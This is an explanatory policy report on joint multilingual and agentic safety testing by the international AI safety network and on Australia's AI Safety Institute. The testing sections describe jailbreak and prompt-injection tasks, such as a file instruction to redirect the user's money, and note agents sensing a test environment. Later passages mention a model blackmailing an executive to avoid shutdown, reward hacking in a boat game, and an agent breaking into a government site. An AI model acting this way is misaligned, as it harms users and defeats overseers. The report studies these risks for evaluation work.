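The second exercise, in February 2025, examined whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. Singapore led it, with Japan as co-lead. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom also took part (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). The languages tested were English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu.

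The testers used two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, but published the results under the labels A and B. The full English set had 699 prompts:

- 251 attempts at jailbreaking or prompt injection;
- 148 prompts about private or sensitive information;
- 100 each about intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime.

The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts into the other languages, though they translated only part of the set into some of them. Singapore then ran the prompts through both models. Another language model, the "judge", marked each response as acceptable or unacceptable and recorded whether it was a refusal. Staff at the participating institutes marked the responses too, and their decisions took precedence over the judge's.

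Human evaluators rated an average of 85.1% of Model A's responses acceptable, and 73.7% of Model B's. Rates in most languages were slightly lower than in English, and all were within about 10 to 15% of the English rate. The models did worst on jailbreaking prompts. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model responded acceptably to only about half of them.

Many of the bad responses began with a warning and then helped anyway. When a user asked in French how to remove a security tag from a shirt, the model warned that this could be illegal, then suggested a strong magnet.

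The exercise was limited because it used a single run in each language, few human markers for most languages, and only two models, which cannot represent the whole market. Translation could also change what a prompt tested. The Canadian team pointed out that T. S. Eliot's work had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so a prompt about infringing his copyright did not describe an offence there.

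The United Kingdom led a separate cybersecurity strand. France contributed a benchmark of its own, while Japan and South Korea translated existing ones.

### What the automated judge missed

The members wanted to know how far they could trust automated judges, which make large tests affordable. The judge and the human markers disagreed on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages: Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%), Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%).

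The Japanese institute's more detailed breakdown shows how misleading such a percentage can be. It covers 400 responses from each model to prompts about crime, privacy and intellectual property.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable according to humans | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, also rejected by the judge | 41 | 11 |
| Of these, accepted by the judge | 40 | 19 |
| Acceptable responses according to humans | 79.8% | 92.5% |
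| Acceptable responses according to the judge | 89.8% | 97.3% |

The judge never rejected a response that humans had accepted. For Model 2, it disagreed with them about acceptability in 19 of 400 cases, or just under 5%, but those 19 were almost two-thirds of the responses that humans had found unacceptable. A judge that accepted everything would have disagreed with the humans only 7.5% of the time, because unacceptable responses were rare. Across both models, the judge missed 59 of 111 unacceptable responses.

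The judge ranked the two models in the same order as the humans did, so it could help with a rough comparison. But a government that used it to estimate how often a model gives harmful answers would have got about half the true figure.

The Japanese team thought the judge showed promise as a screening tool, though that depends on how testers use it. If they reviewed only the responses it rejected, they would waste no time on false alarms but would miss more than half of the harmful responses. They would therefore also have to check a sample of the responses it accepted.

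The human marks also had flaws. Four South Korean reviewers often disagreed with each other, and some changed their minds when they looked at a response again. The Japanese team noted that markers could see the judge's decisions, which may have influenced them and made the disagreement between them and the judge look smaller than it was.

Differences between languages are also hard to interpret. Jailbreaking prompts caused the most disagreement in every non-English language where the members tested them, but the Canadian sets for Cantonese and Farsi contained none. Cantonese had less than 5% disagreement, perhaps partly because its test was easier to mark.

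### Agents that leak data or commit fraud

Every member except the United States took part in the third exercise, in July 2025. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led one on cybersecurity. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes both.

The fraud and leakage strand had 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Hindi was new, while Cantonese and Malay dropped out. The agents could use simulated tools, such as one for reading files, so a mistake could not harm anyone. There were three kinds of task:

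- **A harmful request**, such as finding a fake passport. A safe agent refuses.
- **A harmless request with a prompt injection**, such as an instruction in a file to send the user's money to someone else. A safe agent ignores it.
- **A harmless request that needs care**, such as posting a list of tweets, one of which contains a password. A safe agent leaves out the password or asks the user what to do.

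Human markers judged that the larger agent, which ran on a closed model, passed 46% of tasks on average across the languages, and that the smaller agent, which ran on an open-weight model, passed 23%. These rates are much lower than in the previous exercise, but the models and tasks were different.

The pass rate also measured both safety and competence. An agent could fail by refusing a harmless request or being unable to use a tool. When tested in English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. A 46% pass rate therefore does not mean that the agent behaved dangerously in the other 54% of cases.

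Two automated judges marked the same tasks. One disagreed with humans 15% to 36% of the time, depending on the language, and the other 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili in most categories. For instance, when an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, humans failed it for starting, but some judges passed it because it had not finished.

Each language had 156 tasks, so a difference of two percentage points is only about three tasks, and each result again came from a single run. Translation was harder than before because the testers also had to translate parts of the tools' code. If they translated a name in the task but not in the tool, the tool could fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's safety. Some agents also detected that they were in a simulation, so they might have behaved differently with real accounts.

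### How test settings changed a cyber score

In the cybersecurity strand, the British institute, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two open-source models, labelled E and F, on capture-the-flag challenges. They used 40 professional-level tasks from the Cybench benchmark and 79 from Intercode. The agents had ten attempts at each task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each. Model E succeeded in roughly two-thirds of its Intercode attempts but only about a tenth of its Cybench attempts. The testers then changed one setting at a time.

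**Temperature** controls how random a model's output is. When the testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E tried many more distinct actions on Intercode, but its average score fell by about 39%. Temperature affected Model F much less, perhaps because its other settings already limited the randomness.

Model E ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but doubling the limit hardly improved its score because the model used much of its token allowance repeating ideas that had already failed. This result does not apply to stronger models such as Claude Mythos Preview, which was still improving at a much higher limit.

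The uncertainty in the results fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. About half of the Intercode tasks had both successful and failed attempts.

The available tools had a smaller effect than the testers expected. When the testers removed the Python tool, the agents often ran Python through the command line instead. Their scores fell slightly, but they used many more tokens.

The records of individual runs also revealed faults in the tests. The instructions for one Intercode task gave the name of the file to open as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A government that received only the final score would have attributed those failures to the model.

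### What the later entrants contributed

The table gives the main contributions that Adan and colleagues found in the reports. It leaves out the founders and Singapore.

| Member | Languages and cyber exercise | Agents exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Co-led the language tests, translated a dataset, ran its own tests in Japanese | Checked the English marks, translated and marked Japanese |
| South Korea | Marked Korean, translated cyber tests | Tested the effects of temperature and model size, analysed cyber runs |
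| Canada | Translated and marked Cantonese and Farsi | Translated and marked Farsi, analysed cyber runs |
| France | Marked French, supplied a cyber benchmark | Supplied tasks, tried another model and different instructions for the judge |
| Australia | Ran its own tests in Mandarin | Ran cyber tests, checked the English marks |
| Kenya | Marked Kiswahili | Wrote ten fraud tasks, marked Kiswahili, analysed cyber runs |
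| EU AI Office | Commented on the cyber analysis | Ran cyber tests |

The main benefit of joint testing was that participants could compare results across languages. In France's tests, the models' overall scores in French and English differed by only about one percentage point. Working alone, France might have concluded that English safeguards carry over well to other languages.

South Korea found 98 cases in which a prompt injection worked only in Korean, and 29 in which it worked only in English. In Japan's tests, injections against one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. This suggests that Korean was not unusual, which South Korea could not have known from its own results alone.

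Kenya and Canada depended most on the others. The reports do not record either country running a model in any exercise, so Singapore supplied the responses they marked. Kenya's fraud tasks brought local knowledge into the third exercise, but Singapore ran them and set most of the scoring rules. Adan and colleagues argue that participating in this way does not enable a country to test models independently. They acknowledge that the reports may describe the leads' work more fully than the other participants' work. Canada's similar position also suggests that a lack of money does not fully explain this dependence.

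The reports attribute the Kenyan work to "Kenya AISI", which Adan and colleagues say has a permanent evaluation team. This is surprising because the Kenyan government has not announced a host or budget for an institute. But the same four Kenyans appear to have worked on both exercises, so the country has at least a small group with relevant experience.

No Indian institution took part, although Telugu and Hindi were among the languages with the most disagreement between automated judges and humans. Indian universities could have helped find out why.

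### The new name

The American centre hosted the members' next meeting in San Diego in December 2025, alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, dates the meeting to 4 and 5 December. Afterwards the UK government announced that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES. It attributed the "re-focus" to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

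The new name describes a method, whereas the old one included a purpose (safety) and a type of member (institutes). Dropping "institutes" made the name more accurate, since the EU AI Office is a regulator and Kenya had no formally established institute. The removal of "safety" can be interpreted in at least two ways.

#### A narrower technical task

The network may simply have changed its name to match its work. The reports on the second and third exercises are mostly about translation, scoring and test settings, and the members have no power to make a model safer. The members can agree on how to measure a model even when they disagree about which risks are acceptable.

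Not all members dropped the word "safety". Australia was preparing to announce its AI Safety Institute on 25 November, less than two weeks before the meeting. The institute still presents the joint tests as a way to manage risks before they harm Australians.

#### A retreat under American pressure

On a more critical reading, which the timing supports, the other members may have accepted a neutral name to keep the United States involved. The United States removed "safety" from its own institute's name in June 2025 and did not take part in the agents exercise the following month. It then hosted the meeting at which the network also dropped the word from its name. In its account of the network, NIST referred to promoting innovation, reflecting "American values" and countering authoritarian influence.

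There is no public evidence that the American government demanded the change of name, though. The United Kingdom had replaced "safety" with "security" in its own institute's name even earlier, and it became the network's coordinator at the same meeting, so it had its own reasons to favour the change.

It is also unclear how much changed besides the name. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that the members confirmed a new mandate. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* links the network's work to innovation, jobs and business opportunities. The members' publications since San Diego are better evidence of their priorities than the name or the press coverage.

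### The statement of February 2026 and the guidance that followed

In February 2026 the members published a statement on automated evaluations, in which software, often another language model, scores a model's responses. The statement set out points of agreement and open questions. UK AISI said shared methods could build trust and support the adoption of AI. NIST called the agreement a "preliminary consensus" and noted that it reflected much of the American centre's work, including its draft practices for automated benchmark tests.

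The members developed this work into their first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which they completed in July. It is for third-party evaluators, meaning testers other than the model's developer. Its main recommendations concern four steps:

- **Choosing a test.** Evaluators should first decide why they are testing and define exactly what they want to measure. They should then check that the benchmark measures it and is neither too easy nor too hard.
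- **Comparing models.** The scoring rules should be the same for every model. The prompts may differ if the aim is to find the best each model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may work badly for another.
- **Checking the judge.** Evaluators should compare automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample. The Japanese results show why this is necessary, and also why the sample needs enough harmful responses to reveal what the judge misses.
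- **Recording changes.** If evaluators adjust a prompt or scoring rule during the work, they should document the change and its effect on the results.

The guidance could also help companies and evaluators in the EU, where the code of practice for general-purpose models requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible.

It mostly covers tests of what a model can do. It leaves out tests of safeguards and agents, which took up much of the members' two previous exercises, and tests of a model's tendency to behave in certain ways. It also leaves out the interpretation of results, although the members had made common approaches to interpretation a priority in 2024.

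These omissions give some support to the view that the network has moved away from safety. But the members made them because they expected new evaluators to start with automated tests, and they said they might cover other kinds of tests later.

They also left open whether a cheaper version of a test, which uses less computing power, can count as good practice. Three members wrote papers on other questions from the February statement, according to UK AISI:

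| Author | Question | Main proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | How should evaluators test whole AI systems and not just models? | Use realistic environments and combine automated with human scoring |
| Canada | What information should evaluators share? | Publish aims and methods, but withhold dangerous details and some test data |
| France's INESIA | What should come first when resources are limited? | Start from the decision the test will inform, and begin with quick tests |

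INESIA's advice suits a small institute, because a quick test can show whether a more expensive one is worth running. But a low score on a quick test is only weak evidence that a model is safe.

The members discussed these subjects with companies and civil society groups in Seoul in July 2026, alongside another AI research conference. They plan further guidance, particularly on agents.

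## 2023 to early 2026: Australia moves from proposed guardrails to an institute

Australia announced its AI Safety Institute on 25 November 2025, a year after becoming a founding member of the international network. For much of the previous two years, the government had been planning mandatory "guardrails", or legal duties for organisations that develop or use high-risk AI. A week after announcing the institute, it published a National AI Plan that relied on existing laws instead.

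### The case for new rules

The government opened its discussion paper on safe and responsible AI for comment on 1 June 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australian Government's interim response to safe and responsible AI consultation* reports more than 500 submissions, over a fifth of them from individuals.

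In its interim response of 17 January 2024, the government concluded that existing laws did not adequately address the risks of AI and that voluntary commitments were not enough. *Australian Government Interim Response on the regulation of AI*, a summary by the law firm Mallesons, adds that the government had not yet decided whether to amend existing laws or take another approach. The government wanted to leave low-risk uses alone, such as software that plans parcel deliveries.

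A temporary expert group helped the industry department work out the details. ADM+S's *Australian Government proposes ‘Mandatory Guardrails’ for High-Risk AI* (2024) names Bill Simpson-Young of the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, as a member. The May 2024 budget provided A$15.7 million over two years for AI policy, regulation and related work. InnovationAus reported that the government was finalising the country's first dedicated AI regulation.

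On 5 September 2024 the government published a proposals paper on mandatory guardrails and a Voluntary AI Safety Standard. The standard closely matched the proposed duties, as the law firm Corrs explained in *Australia releases proposed mandatory guardrails for AI regulation*. Companies could use it to prepare for the proposed law, but the standard set no penalty for those that ignored it.

### The ten guardrails

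The proposals paper, Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), set out ten duties:

| Guardrail | What an organisation would have to do |
|---|---|
| 1. Accountability | Publish who is responsible for its AI and how it will comply |
| 2. Risk management | Identify risks, reduce them and watch for new ones |
| 3. Data and security | Check the quality, origin and legality of data, and protect the system |
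| 4. Testing | Test before release and monitor the system afterwards |
| 5. Human oversight | Make sure people can understand the system and intervene |
| 6. Informing users | Tell people when AI affects decisions about them, when they are dealing with AI and, as far as possible, when content is AI-generated |
| 7. Complaints | Let people challenge the use of AI or its results |
| 8. Supply chain | Share information with other organisations that build or use the system |
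| 9. Records | Keep documents that outsiders can use to check compliance |
| 10. Conformity assessment | Demonstrate compliance before release, and again at intervals or after major changes |

Under these duties, the developer of software that sorts job applications, for example, would test whether it treated groups of applicants differently and explain its data and limitations to employers. An employer would tell applicants about the software, give them a way to complain, and have someone qualified to review its decisions. If the software began rejecting suitable people, the employer would have to report the fault to the developer.

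The department wanted to give each duty to whoever could best control the risk. A developer that runs a model on its own servers keeps control of it, while a company that downloads an open model can change it. The department had not decided how much a company could change a model before taking on a developer's duties.

It also left open whether developers would carry out their own conformity assessments or whether independent assessors, regulators or other government bodies would do so. Self-assessment would be easier to introduce, but a company has an interest in passing its own product. Independent assessment would require more specialists, and the department recognised that it might need a different arrangement at first if too few were available.

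Two of the proposed duties were especially relevant to frontier models. Developers of general-purpose models would have to red-team them for dangerous capabilities. Organisations training the largest models would have to disclose the training to the government if the models might develop such capabilities. Disclosure could have given Australia early warning of new models, but most of the developers were abroad, so the government would have needed a way to enforce the duty there.

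### Which AI was "high-risk"

The department proposed two ways for AI to fall under the guardrails. The first depended on its intended or foreseeable use. An organisation would consider six principles:

- possible harm to people's human rights;
- possible harm to their physical or mental health or safety;
- legal or similarly significant effects on them;
- harm to groups, including the collective rights of cultural groups;
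- harm to the economy, society, the environment or the rule of law;
- the severity and extent of all these effects.

Software that assesses whether someone is suitable for a job would be high-risk, for example, but software that fills in payroll forms from attendance records probably would not. Using facial recognition to unlock a phone would not necessarily be high-risk, but a shop's use of it to identify suspected thieves might be.

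The EU had instead listed high-risk uses in its AI Act, and Canada had proposed a list too. A list is easier to apply, but it can include harmless products and miss new high-risk ones. The Australian principles were more flexible, but a company would have to judge its own product's risk and might be tempted to rate it low. The department asked for views on both approaches, and on whether to ban some uses altogether.

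The second way covered general-purpose models. The department proposed applying the guardrails to all of them, because nobody could foresee all their uses. Its definition included any model that people could use or adapt for a variety of purposes, so it would have covered many small models as well as frontier ones. The department therefore asked whether it should use a technical threshold, such as 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ computing operations, or rely on advice from a scientific panel.

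### Three legal routes

The government could have made the guardrails mandatory in three ways:

- **Domain-specific:** amend existing laws where necessary, one field at a time.
- **Framework:** pass one law with common definitions and guardrails, then amend existing laws so that they work with it.
- **Whole economy:** pass an Australian AI Act with its own arrangements for monitoring and enforcement.

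The domain-specific route would have drawn on existing regulators' knowledge. The medical devices regulator, for instance, already examines some products before patients can use them. But a general-purpose model belongs to no single field, so its developer might escape rules written for hospitals or banks. An AI Act would have avoided this gap but might have given some companies two sets of similar duties. The framework was a compromise between the two approaches.

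The consultation lasted four weeks, and the government had published more than 270 submissions by 17 October 2024, according to *Taking responsibility* (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024). There appears to be no published count of how many favoured each route. *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (Angus, Bailo and colleagues, 2024) agreed with the government that existing laws and enforcement were not fit for purpose. The Law Council of Australia, the lawyers' national body, was also broadly favourable, calling the government's paper "thoughtfully prepared" in *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024).

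Some industry groups supported the general approach too. AusPayNet, the payments industry body, gave its "general support" in *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024). The AIIA, which represents the information technology industry, asked for clear rules based on risk, but with enough flexibility to allow innovation, in its *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024).

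Other submissions focused more on the details. The Reserve Bank of Australia made no specific recommendations in its *Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI*, but it wanted the department to clarify what counted as high-risk. The Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney (HTI, 2024) argued that new legislation should build on existing laws and enforcement. The six submissions differ more over how to design the rules than over whether Australia needed any, though they may not be representative of the several hundred submitted.

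### The Productivity Commission's advice

The strongest challenge came from the Productivity Commission, the government's own advisory body on economic policy. In December 2024 the government had asked it to review the plans for regulating AI and consider the technology's economic benefits. In an interim report in August 2025, the commission recommended that the government pause work on the guardrails. At the time the government still appeared to be preparing to regulate, possibly through an AI Act, according to Information Age's *AI laws should be a last resort*.

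The Productivity Commission wanted the government to start by looking for gaps in existing rules. For each use of AI, officials would ask how much risk it added compared with the status quo, and whether current rules could deal with that risk if regulators improved their guidance or enforcement. If not, the government would try to change the rules in a way that applied to any technology, and would introduce AI-specific rules only if that also failed. According to techpartner.news' *Productivity Commission calls for less regulation to drive AI adoption*, the commission applied the same test to the guardrails, so it had not ruled them out completely.

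In the recruitment example, an employer that rejects applicants because of their race can break discrimination law whether a manager or a computer makes the decision, so a new AI law might only repeat this prohibition. But rejected applicants may not know that software assessed them, and the employer may not understand why the software gave them a low score. The commission's approach therefore works best where someone can notice the harm and trace its cause. The department had proposed testing, notices and records partly to prevent such harm and partly to help people use the rights they already had.

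The commission also estimated that AI could add A$116 billion to the economy over ten years. That figure does not measure how much the guardrails would reduce this gain. The industry department had argued a year earlier that rules could have the opposite effect, because low public trust was slowing the use of AI and effective rules could encourage businesses to adopt it. Both effects are possible, since a small company might postpone buying AI because of the paperwork, and a hospital might buy it sooner if the supplier had to test it.

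Business groups welcomed the commission's advice, but artists and unions raised concerns, according to The Daily Aus' *Report advises against strict AI rules in Australia*. The commission went further than some industry requests, since the AIIA had asked for flexible rules rather than a pause.

### The dropped advisory body

The government also abandoned a plan for a permanent group of outside experts. Ed Husic, then industry minister, had announced the AI Advisory Body in 2024, and by February 2025 the department had chosen 12 nominees from 275 applicants. Husic asked the nominees for documents, but they then heard nothing for six months, according to Information Age's *Govt spent 200k on AI group before axing it*, which drew on documents the government released under a Senate order.

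In August 2025 the department asked the office of Husic's successor, Tim Ayres, for permission to tell all the applicants that the body would not go ahead. An adviser approved telling only the 12 nominees. The selection had cost A$188,337, including advertising and background checks. Officials received talking points that attributed the decision to the "rapidly evolving landscape of AI", which does not explain why outside advice had become less useful.

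A government spokesperson later said that a "more dynamic and responsive approach" had superseded the body. But about three months before ministers announced the institute, the department was already preparing to inform the nominees. Ministers may have been planning the institute by then, since Ayres said in November that work on it had taken place over the previous few months. The released documents, as Information Age describes them, do not show whether he dropped the body because of the institute.

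The institute could not fully replace the advisory body. Its technical staff would be able to test models, which part-time advisers could hardly do, but they would be public servants in the minister's own department. Outside experts would probably have found it easier to disagree with the minister publicly. Startup Daily described the change as a move towards technical skills inside the government and away from permanent outside oversight.

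### The push for an institute

The Gradient Institute (2025) drew a different conclusion in its response to the commission's interim report, urging the government to set up a national body to research, monitor and measure the capabilities and risks of AI. The institute expected this knowledge to help the government raise productivity and manage "profound risks".

This proposal fit the commission's advice better than the guardrails did. A body that only measures AI imposes no duties on companies, and it could help officials find the legal gaps the commission wanted them to look for. For example, officials can hardly judge whether existing laws deal with AI-assisted cyberattacks if nobody in government knows what the latest models can do.

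Australia's international position also made the lack of an institute harder to defend. By late 2025, Australia and Kenya were the only founding members of the network that had not announced an institute or named an equivalent body. In the transcript *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute* (Ayres, 2025), Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, said that Australia had committed at the Seoul summit to establishing an institute. The Seoul texts did not require any signatory to establish one, but by calling it a commitment, the ministers accepted that Australia had been slow to act.

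### The announcement and the National AI Plan

Ayres and Charlton announced the institute on 25 November 2025, during Australia's National AI Week. It would test AI models, share information across the government and advise ministers when laws needed updating. Ayres expected it to be running early in 2026 but left the amount of funding to the government's mid-year budget update.

At the press conference, Charlton argued that an institute was preferable to fixed rules because any rules introduced that day would be out of date in six or twelve months. This is a good argument against detailed technical limits, such as a list of dangerous models, but a weaker one against the guardrails, most of which required organisations to follow procedures such as testing a system and keeping records. The department had also designed the guardrails to change as the technology did.

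The government published the National AI Plan on 2 December. Its safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, makes existing laws the "foundation" for dealing with AI risks and does not mention the mandatory guardrails. Regulators keep responsibility for their own fields and report gaps in the law to the institute. The government also promised targeted changes and was considering further restrictions on "nudify" apps, which create fake nude images of real people.

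This was a considerable change from January 2024, when the government had found existing laws inadequate. Reviews since then had given it some new evidence. Treasury had found that consumer law protected buyers of AI products as strongly as buyers of other goods, with only minor points to clarify, and reviews of healthcare and medical software had examined specific laws. However, a consumer law review cannot establish whether Australia is prepared for a model that helps people build biological weapons.

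The plan divides the institute's work into "upstream" risks, which come from a model's capabilities and training, and "downstream" harms to people who use AI or are affected by it. Existing regulators have more experience with downstream harms. The department had acknowledged in 2024 that Australia had few rules specifically for AI development, so the institute would often have less law to rely on for upstream risks.

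The safety chapter also directs businesses to voluntary guidance on six "essential practices" from the National AI Centre, the government body that promotes AI use. Many companies could still follow procedures similar to the guardrails, but they would have no new legal duty to test their products or handle complaints.

### The budget

The government gave the institute A$29.8 million over four years from the 2025–26 financial year, and A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30. Both figures appear in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' February 2026 briefing to Charlton and match those in the Parliament of Australia's *Table Request from Canavan to Secretary DISR*, a document from a Senate budget hearing.

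This averages A$7.45 million a year over the first four years. The continuing funding makes the institute more secure than a temporary project, but a later government can still cut it. The Pearls and Irritations opinion piece *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* called the institute underfunded and said the British institute had 16 times as much funding.

### The set-up plan

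In a submission to ministers dated 24 November 2025, the department described how it would build the institute. It later released part of the submission under freedom of information law. Some of the work had already begun, including monitoring AI risks and cooperating with other countries. The department still needed to hire technical staff, buy computer systems and set up a project board, and it expected the summer holidays in December and January to slow this down.

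In-house testing of frontier models was one of the more difficult parts, and the department planned to have it working by 30 April 2026. It listed recruitment, computer procurement and security as the main dependencies and risks. The date applied only to the institute's ability to test, and the released pages contain no promise that developers would provide unreleased models by then.

By February the department had settled on making the institute a branch of its Technology and Digital Policy Division, with four teams:

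- **Emerging AI Risks** would follow new developments and reports of harm.
- **Technical AI Safety Evaluation** would test advanced systems and do research.
- **AI Risk Advisory** would advise agencies and regulators, and work with outside experts and the intelligence agencies.
- **AI Regulatory Engagement** would handle requests from other public bodies and track what regulators did about the risks.

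Only one of the four teams would mainly test models. The others would help the rest of the government understand and use the results, which makes sense because many regulators share responsibility for AI. But the February briefing describes no way for the institute to make those regulators act, and it states that the institute has no statutory powers and "is not a compliance or enforcement body".

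In the public announcement, *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, Ayres and Charlton (2025) promised the "capability to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law". The National AI Plan more accurately described the institute's role as supporting existing regulators. If the institute found that a recruitment tool discriminated against women, for example, it could pass the evidence to the responsible regulator but could not order the developer to fix the tool.

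### Replacement or preparation

One interpretation is that the institute replaced regulation. In the November submission, the department called it a "key element of Australia's regulatory approach", and a week after announcing the institute, the government published a plan without the guardrails. Charlton also presented the institute as an alternative to legislation in his argument about outdated rules. The difference was substantial for companies because the guardrails would have required them to test and document high-risk AI, while the institute only gave the government a better chance of finding problems itself.

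The more favourable interpretation is that the institute was a step towards better regulation. Ministers told it to advise on where laws needed updating, and the plan called for regulators to report legal gaps to it. The government also said it would "not hesitate to intervene" if Australia needed more regulation. Even the commission's approach allowed AI-specific rules once officials had shown that other laws could not deal with a problem, and the institute could supply some of the evidence.

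The first interpretation fits the decisions of late 2025 better. The government had already consulted twice and drafted ten guardrails, so it could have continued work on them while setting up the institute. Instead it dropped them without setting a date to reconsider them or saying what evidence would change its mind. The November 2026 proposals for an AI regulator show that the institute did not prevent a return to regulation, but they are not evidence that ministers planned that return when they created the institute.

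## 2026: Australia's institute at work and the plan for a regulator

Australia's AI Safety Institute spent its first months hiring specialists, signing agreements with foreign institutes and starting research projects. In July 2026 the government still expected existing regulators to handle AI safety. Four months later, after an AI agent from OpenAI had broken into an Australian government website, the government announced a new regulator for companies that develop frontier models. The institute would test the models and give the regulator technical advice.

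### Staff, goals and partners

The institute's general manager is Kate Conroy, a philosopher and air force reservist, according to Weatherall (2026) in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*. Charlton said in *AI Safety Forum*, a speech he gave in Sydney in July, that Paul Salmon would join her that month as head of safety science research. Other members of the team had worked at the British institute and Google DeepMind.

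The institute has three goals, according to Australia's AI Safety Institute's *About us*:

- to analyse and test new AI models and applications;
- to help regulators and other agencies respond to the risks and harms of AI;
- to shape the development, use and international governance of AI in Australia's interests.

The institute's main technical partners are the science agency CSIRO and the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), which handles signals intelligence and cybersecurity. The National AI Centre turns the institute's findings into practical guidance for businesses and the public.

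On 25 May 2026 Charlton and the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, signed a memorandum of understanding between their countries' institutes. The institutes will share research and information about frontier models, including their possible uses in cyberattacks and cyber defence. They will also collaborate on evaluation methods and may exchange staff, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. Australia signed an agreement with the Canadian institute the same month. Charlton said the two agreements gave Australia access to testing methods, expertise and intelligence about risks. He did not mention access to unreleased models, which the partners could hardly promise without the developers' permission.

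The Australian institute also works with frontier AI developers under memorandums of understanding, but its description of this work does not name the companies. Without the names and terms, outsiders cannot tell whether the developers have promised to provide models before release or only to exchange information.

### Whether testing started on time

The industry department planned to have in-house testing of frontier models working by 30 April 2026. In July, Charlton said the institute was "already testing frontier AI models with technical partners" and had started testing in its first month of operations.

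It is unclear when that first month was. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* dates the institute's launch to early 2026, which would mean testing began before the deadline. But in mid-July the government still called the institute's establishment "recent", so the first month could have been well after April.

Testing with partners also does not show that the institute could test models on its own, since a partner might supply the computers, the test questions or even most of the testers. Charlton did not name any models or partners, and the institute does not appear to have published its own results by early December, so his claim that it was "inside the engine rooms of frontier AI" is hard to check. Australian experts did have some experience, having run cyber tests for the international network before the institute existed.

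### Risks among interacting agents

The institute is working with the Gradient Institute on what can go wrong when many AI agents interact. Charlton compared this to city traffic, where congestion can build up even if every driver follows the rules. Businesses might use agents to negotiate contracts, arrange deliveries and answer customers, and the whole system could fail while each agent worked as intended. No single company would be able to see or control all of it.

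The project also examines how malicious instructions, deceptive information and mistakes spread between agents. Testing agents one at a time may not be enough, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose every agent that accepts a false message, such as a notice that a supplier has changed its bank account, forwards it to ten others. If 5% of recipients accept the message, each forwarding agent leads to an average of 0.5 new acceptances, and the message soon dies out. If 20% accept it, the average is two, so a single agent leads to 32 new acceptances in the fifth round (2⁵), as long as the message keeps reaching new agents.

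Someone testing a single agent might consider a rejection rate of either 95% or 80% acceptable, but only the 95% rate prevents the message from spreading widely. The spread also depends on how many other agents each agent contacts, which the developer of a single agent may not know.

The two institutes are developing a framework to help researchers, policymakers and companies understand these risks. They had not finished it by July and do not appear to have published a final version since.

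### Overseeing capable systems

With support from the institute and British partners, CSIRO leads a second project, on how people can oversee and verify capable AI systems at scale. This is part of AI alignment, which is research on how to make AI systems do what people intend.

Charlton illustrated the problem with a 2016 experiment in which OpenAI researchers trained an AI system to play a boat-racing game. They wanted it to win the race but rewarded it for points, which it could earn by hitting targets along the course. The system learned to collect points by driving in circles in a lagoon. It never finished the race, but it scored higher than any human player.

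Anyone who watched the boat could see what had gone wrong. A system that writes thousands of lines of code or manages a power grid is much harder to check. People could use another AI system to check its work and review only a sample themselves, but the checker might miss serious faults, as the automated judges did in the network's joint tests. Charlton expected results from the CSIRO project later in 2026, but none appear to have come out by early December.

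He also described a simulation in which a model used blackmail in 96% of trials to stop an executive from shutting it down. The researchers had engineered the situation, and Charlton said nobody had seen such behaviour in the real world. He wanted governments to act while misbehaviour was "still confined to the testing lab". About three weeks earlier, an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website, but the government did not yet know about it.

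### The argument over money

The institute had a budget of just under A$30 million over four years. Fraser (2026), in *Australia just outlined more 'AI safety' priorities*, argued that the institute lacked the resources for the wide range of activities the government expected of it. Many participants at the July forum strongly supported a much larger budget, according to Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney.

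Weatherall compared the budget with about A$460 million for the British institute in the 2025 spending review, A$11 million a year for Singapore's institute and A$50 million over five years for Canada's. Australia's average of about A$7.5 million a year is not far below the Canadian and Singaporean amounts, so the comparison is a stronger argument for a moderate increase than for matching the United Kingdom. She also mentioned that OpenAI had spent US$19 billion on research and development in 2025, but that figure is less relevant because testing a model costs far less than building one.

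In his speech, Charlton offered partnerships rather than more money. He expected the Australian institute to benefit directly from the British institute's "hard-won experience". This should save Australia some of the cost of developing tests, but its institute still needs staff to run the tests, interpret the results and explain them to regulators. In November a parliamentary committee on AI also recommended more funding for the institute.

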